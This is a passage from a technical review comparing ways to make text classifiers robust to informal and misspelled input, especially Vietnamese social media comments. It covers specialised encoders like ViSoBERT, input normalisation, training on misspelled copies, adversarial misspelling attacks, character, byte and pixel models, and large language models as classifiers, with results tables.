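| XLM-R-base | Web pages in 100 languages | 58.67 | 63.39 | 76.38 | 76.55 |
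| XLM-T | As XLM-R, then 198 million tweets | 59.86 | 63.48 | 75.60 | 76.66 |
| Bernice | 2.5 billion tweets | 60.68 | 64.32 | 74.90 | 76.89 |
| ViSoBERT | Vietnamese social media | 65.88 | 68.77 | 77.75 | 79.06 |

On emotion classification, ViSoBERT scored 3.3 points higher than PhoBERT-large, which has nearly four times as many parameters. It scored 4.5 points higher than PhoBERT-base, a fairer comparison because both encoders have twelve layers. Doubling PhoBERT's layers gained only 1.1 points. ViSoBERT is smaller than PhoBERT-base almost entirely because its vocabulary has 15,000 entries instead of 64,000. Each entry needs 768 parameters, so the smaller vocabulary saves about 38 million.

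ViSoBERT did not win everywhere. On sentiment, where most of the texts have standard spelling, the large version of XLM-R scored 78.21.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which aspects of ViSoBERT made it successful. It differs from PhoBERT in its pre-training text, tokeniser and training settings. They also chose the share of word pieces to hide during pre-training by comparing results on these same five tasks, an advantage the other encoders did not have.

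XLM-T is XLM-R with the same tokeniser and further pre-training on tweets in many languages. The extra training raised the emotion score by 1.2 points, barely changed the hate speech and spam scores, and lowered the sentiment score by 0.8. Bernice used tweets for both pre-training and its tokeniser, but still scored five points lower than ViSoBERT on emotion. Training on informal text in general therefore does not explain ViSoBERT's lead, which probably required informal text in Vietnamese, a tokeniser suited to that text, or both.

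It is also unclear how much text ViSoBERT was trained on. The paper describes the model as pre-trained "from scratch" in one place, but its ethics statement describes further pre-training of XLM-R. If the ethics statement is right, ViSoBERT also benefited from XLM-R's 2.5 terabytes of text, and a developer who trains an encoder from scratch on 1 GB of comments may get a worse one.

ViSoBERT's advantage was larger when a separate network, a BiLSTM, took the encoders' word vectors as input. ViSoBERT's vectors gave a macro-F1 of 59.16 on emotion, compared with 50.55 for PhoBERT-large's. Full fine-tuning apparently lets PhoBERT make up for some of what it did not learn about informal spelling in pre-training.

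### A new encoder or normalised input

Two studies, the ViSoBERT paper and *BERTweet* (Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen, 2020), make it possible to compare changing the encoder with normalising the input on the same datasets. *BERTweet* presents an encoder pre-trained on 850 million English tweets. Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen fine-tuned it and four general encoders on tweets, with and without dictionaries that replace non-standard words.

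The general encoder in the table is PhoBERT-large for Vietnamese and RoBERTa-base for English. The Vietnamese scores are macro-F1. The English sentiment score is recall averaged over the three classes, and the English irony score is F1 for ironic tweets.

| Task | General encoder, raw | General encoder, normalised | Social media encoder, raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese emotion | 62.55 | 62.71 | 65.88 |
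| Vietnamese hate speech | 65.14 | 65.41 | 68.77 |
| Vietnamese sentiment | 76.22 | 76.61 | 77.75 |
| Vietnamese spam reviews | 76.88 | 76.12 | 79.06 |
| English sentiment | 71.6 | 71.8 | 73.2 |
| English irony | 71.0 | 71.2 | 74.6 |

In every row, changing the encoder raised the score more than normalising the text did. The English scores are averages over five training runs, so they are more reliable than most of the Vietnamese ones. All the English tweets, including the "raw" ones, had user names and links replaced with markers and emoji replaced with words, so the comparison isolates the effect of the dictionaries.

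Across five encoders and two English tasks, the dictionaries raised two scores, left two unchanged and lowered six. The largest loss was 1.3 points, for RoBERTa-large on irony. In the BERTweet paper, Nguyen and colleagues take this as support for an earlier view that normalising tweets loses information. Irony may be especially vulnerable because exaggerated spelling can signal it.

These results may overstate the advantage of changing the encoder. Both studies normalised with rules or dictionaries rather than a good neural normaliser. BERTweet's pre-training tweets date from 2012 to 2020, so they could include some of the test tweets, though not their labels. However, even with the neural normaliser in the Vietnamese framework, which raised its emotion score by two points, PhoBERT remained three points behind ViSoBERT.

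A developer can also do both, but normalising ViSoBERT's input with rules added only about 0.1 points on most tasks.

The resources needed depend on whether a suitable encoder already exists. Researchers can download ViSoBERT, and using it adds no step before classification. It has half as many layers as PhoBERT-large and splits comments into fewer pieces, so it should run faster. Building a new encoder takes more computing time and money. Training BERTweet took eight data-centre graphics cards about four weeks, or about 224 card-days, while ViSoBERT took about six card-days. Gorman and Pinter estimate that even the second-hand hardware for a low-budget method of training a BERT-style model would cost about $4,000, which they think is beyond many academic groups.

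Adapting an existing encoder may take less compute than training a new one. IndoBERTweet, for example, is an Indonesian BERT that was given extra vocabulary from Indonesian tweets and trained further.

### Training on misspelled copies

Another method changes the labelled examples instead of the encoder. A program copies a labelled comment, misspells some of its words and adds the copy to the training set with the same label. To imitate missing diacritics, it would change "đi ngủ" (go to bed) in a harmless comment to "di ngu" and keep the harmless label. The classifier can then learn that "ngu" after "di" is not the insult.

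A normaliser's dictionary can also be used in reverse, to add misspellings to training text. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation using Lexical Transformations and Label Injection for Twitter Data* (2023) calls this "inverse lexical normalization". Its program replaced standard words with listed variants 75% of the time, turning "you" into "u", "uuuu" or "youuuu". Of the changes tested, this one helped BERT most, but the task was labelling parts of speech rather than classifying whole texts. The same dictionary could be used to normalise test comments and to misspell training comments, which would allow a fair comparison of the two methods.

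Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, tested training on misspelled copies for a task that labels whole texts. BERT had to identify the purpose of flight enquiries (the ATIS dataset) and commands to a voice assistant (SNIPS), such as "Play a song by Bob Dylan". A program made the training copies. The test requests contained misspellings collected from real writers, contained abbreviations added by people, or were written entirely in capital letters. The table shows accuracy.

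| Copies added to training | ATIS: misspelled | ATIS: abbreviated | ATIS: capitals | SNIPS: misspelled | SNIPS: abbreviated | SNIPS: capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 85.5 | 72.2 | 98.7 | 97.6 | 23.3 |
| Misspelled | 97.6 | 86.2 | 75.4 | 98.9 | 97.3 | 24.6 |
| Abbreviated | 97.3 | 88.2 | 72.7 | 98.1 | 98.3 | 24.7 |
| Capitals | 97.0 | 84.5 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 98.7 |
| Mixture | 98.0 | 89.2 | 98.3 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 98.6 |

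Misspellings hardly affected classification accuracy, although the test program had altered 15% of the words, so training on misspelled copies could improve it very little. The copies helped much more with a second task, finding details such as cities and times in the request. On misspelled text, they raised F1 for that task from 86.5 to 94.6 on ATIS and from 91.2 to 94.9 on SNIPS. These results also suggest that training on randomly generated typos can prepare a model for real ones.

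Capital letters greatly reduced accuracy because BERT's tokeniser breaks capitalised words into fragments, such as "W", "O", "U" and "LD" for "WOULD". Training on capitals solved the problem completely, while training on misspellings or abbreviations barely helped. Normalising the test requests to lower case would have been simpler and should have restored nearly all of the accuracy, because most ATIS training requests are in lower case.

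Abbreviating the ATIS requests lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, and training on artificially abbreviated copies recovered only 2.7 of them, or 22%. Sengupta and colleagues found that the program that made these copies had produced only 40% of the abbreviations in the ATIS test, which included travel terms such as "tix" for "tickets", compared with 74% for SNIPS. The 22% is uncertain because the ATIS test has only 99 abbreviated requests. Training on copies that contained synonyms but no abbreviations raised accuracy by the same amount.

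Combining the mixture with *subword regularisation* gave the best result on abbreviated ATIS requests, 91.6%, and recovered about half of the loss. Subword regularisation sometimes splits correctly spelled words at random during training, for example "fly" into "f" and "ly", so that the model learns to use fragments. Used alone, it lowered accuracy on unaltered ATIS requests from 97.9% to 95.7%.

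Sengupta and colleagues also tried putting misspellings into a short extra round of pre-training, which helped much less than adding copies during fine-tuning. The full mixture raised training time from 13 to 57 minutes on ATIS and from 23 to 102 minutes on SNIPS. That extra time is needed only once, whereas a normaliser has to process every new message.

### Errors the copies do not contain

Training on one type of error often doesn't help with other types. Sperduti and Moreo describe a 2018 experiment in which Heigold and colleagues trained grammatical taggers and translation programs on clean text, scrambled words, swapped letters or replaced letters, and then tested each one on every type. Performance fell noticeably when the errors in the test differed from those in training. In another experiment they describe, language inference models (which predict whether one sentence follows from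 another) still performed poorly on artificial misspellings after fine-tuning on them.

Training on realistic errors can help less than training on artificial ones. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (2021) discusses translation experiments by Belinkov and Bisk in which training on most kinds of artificial error protected the model against similar errors, but adding common human misspellings almost always made translation worse. A classifier might tolerate such training better because it doesn't have to produce a whole correct sentence.

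Sperduti and Moreo add that misspelled copies go out of date as language changes, and that they usually contain some types of error far more often than real text does. A normaliser's dictionary also goes out of date, but it may be easier to update, because a developer can add a new abbreviation in seconds, while a classifier trained on copies has to be retrained to learn it.

### Noisy training compared with correction

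Pruthi and colleagues compared both methods in their experiment on deliberately misspelled film reviews. For one version of BERT, they doubled the training set with copies containing random one-letter changes. For another, they repeatedly searched for changes that made the current classifier fail and added those examples to its training data, a method called *adversarial training*. They also tested After the Deadline, a free spelling corrector. The table shows the accuracy with each approach.

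| Defence | No attack | One letter changed | Two letters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Training on random changes | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Spelling corrector | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Word recogniser | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Adversarial training recovered about 3% of the accuracy lost to a one-letter attack, and training on random changes increased the loss. The ready-made corrector recovered 48%, and Pruthi and colleagues' own word recogniser recovered 66%. The classifiers trained on misspellings had learned their training examples well but could not cope with attacks on new words. The team suggests that a recogniser learns more because it is trained with the correct answer for every misspelled word, while a classifier gets only one sentiment label per review.

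Jones and colleagues found the same ranking with their stronger attack, which can alter every word. Averaged over six tasks, BERT's accuracy was 6.6% without a defence, 12.2% when misspelled copies were added to the training data, and 35.3% with a word recogniser. They also point out that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and has to be repeated for each task, whereas one recogniser can serve many classifiers.

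These attackers looked for whatever spelling the classifier handled worst, so the results are weak evidence about accidental typos. Náplava and colleagues used more natural errors to compare training models on a mixture of clean and misspelled text with correcting the text first, using a program that also fixes grammar. Training on the mixture worked better for translation, where the model was large and had plenty of examples, while correction worked better for grammatical analysis, where examples were scarce. In 2021 they knew of no other work that compared the two methods.

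By that reasoning, correction should suit a small dataset such as UIT-VSMEC, which has 5,548 training comments. But grammatical analysis labels every word, so it depends more on correct spelling than emotion recognition does. None of these comparisons used Vietnamese. A more informative test would train PhoBERT on a mixture of comments with and without diacritics, and compare it with a version given comments whose diacritics had been restored.

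### Characters, bytes and pixels

A model can also avoid using a fixed list of word pieces. A character-level model takes one letter at a time and learns to combine letters into words. A byte-level model takes single bytes, so 256 possible values cover every language. A pixel-based model takes an image of the text, cut into small patches. These models don't have to fragment an unfamiliar spelling, because they start from small units for every word.

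A classifier that reads individual letters is not necessarily robust to misspelling. Pruthi and colleagues attacked BERT and three versions of a BiLSTM with different inputs. The last column shows accuracy after a one-letter attack with the word recogniser in place.

| Input | No attack | One letter changed | Two letters changed | One change, with recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 79.2 | 58.6 | 40.2 | 63.2 |
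| Characters | 70.3 | 32.6 | 14.0 | 55.2 |
| Words and characters | 80.5 | 56.6 | 35.6 | 61.5 |
| Word pieces (BERT) | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 | 75.0 |

The character-level classifier was the least accurate on unaltered reviews. Under attack, BERT lost the most accuracy, followed by the character-level classifier. Both treat every misspelling as a different input, which gives the attacker many versions to try. A whole-word classifier replaces nearly all misspellings of "beautiful" with the same "unknown" marker, so the attacker can effectively delete the word but do little else. The recogniser helped all four classifiers, and it helped the character-level one more than the other two BiLSTMs.

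Random typos may give a different result, because they aren't chosen to do the most harm. In Moradi and Samwald's tests, random one-letter errors lowered accuracy less for the character-based ELMo than for RoBERTa.

Some methods ignore part of the spelling. Sperduti and Moreo describe their earlier method, BE-sort, which puts the inner letters of each word in alphabetical order, so "embedding" and the scrambled "edbemindg" both become "ebddeimng". Word vectors learned from sorted text did almost as well on 17 tests of word meaning as vectors learned from ordinary text. Sorting takes very little computation, but it only helps when letters are in the wrong order. It would not connect "ko" with "không" or restore a missing diacritic.

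Small units make the input longer. The opening of the Vietnamese comment about the toy, "cái con đồ chơi đó mua ở đâu nhỉ", is nine pieces for ViSoBERT, but 32 characters or 45 bytes with spaces. In a standard encoder, some of the computation grows in proportion to length, and the part where every unit exchanges information with every other grows with the square of length. Bytes would therefore need between 5 and 25 times as much computation as pieces in an encoder of the same size. Designers can reduce this by merging units early or using smaller networks. Gmail's spam classifier, for example, needed much less computation with the character-based RETVec.

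Byte-level models still need Unicode normalisation, because Unicode can encode é in two ways that use different bytes. Gorman and Pinter make this point about character-level models too, and suggest that models that process text as images may avoid the problem.

Images also help with lookalike characters. Sperduti and Moreo report that PIXEL, a language model pre-trained on the same text as BERT but rendered as images, was highly resilient to such characters. In Vietnamese, "ngu" (an insult) and "ngủ" ("sleep") look similar, which might help a pixel-based model cope with missing diacritics but might also make the two words harder to tell apart.

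*Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations* (2021) compared a translation model that works from images of text with one that uses word pieces, after altering every eligible word. The image-based model did better. Running a spellchecker first did not close the gap, and it sometimes made translation worse. Here, changing the model worked better than correcting its input, but the noise was extreme and a classifier does not need to recover every word.

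### Large language models as classifiers

A large language model can label a comment without fine-tuning or a separate normaliser, and its pre-training text already contains much informal writing. Sperduti and Moreo know of no methods designed specifically to reduce the effect of misspellings on these models. They note that research on new remedies has declined since the models appeared, probably because experiments with the models are expensive.

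Some early tests put the misspellings in the instructions instead of the text to be labelled. Sperduti and Moreo report that misspelled prompts caused significant losses in two 2024 benchmarks, PromptRobust and eBench, although GPT-4 was much more resilient than the other models. Those models are now old. Developers can also proofread their instructions, so this problem does not require a normaliser that rewrites users' comments.

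Normalising the comments themselves can recover only the accuracy lost to misspellings. In the French tests described earlier, Qwen3-32B lost an average of 0.7 points to typos, missing accents and missing apostrophes. Perfect correction would recover roughly that much, and a real normaliser would recover less. Normalisation could help more in languages and types of text where the losses are larger, such as Vietnamese without diacritics.

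Rewriting also adds cost and delay. A language model may need to generate only a word or two to label a comment, but to normalise it, the model has to generate the whole comment again, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A 25-token comment therefore needs about 25 extra generation steps. The price may rise proportionally less than the number of steps, because the model also has to process the instructions and examples, which can be much longer than the comment. Where both approaches are similarly accurate, labelling the raw comment is cheaper and keeps the original spelling available as a clue.
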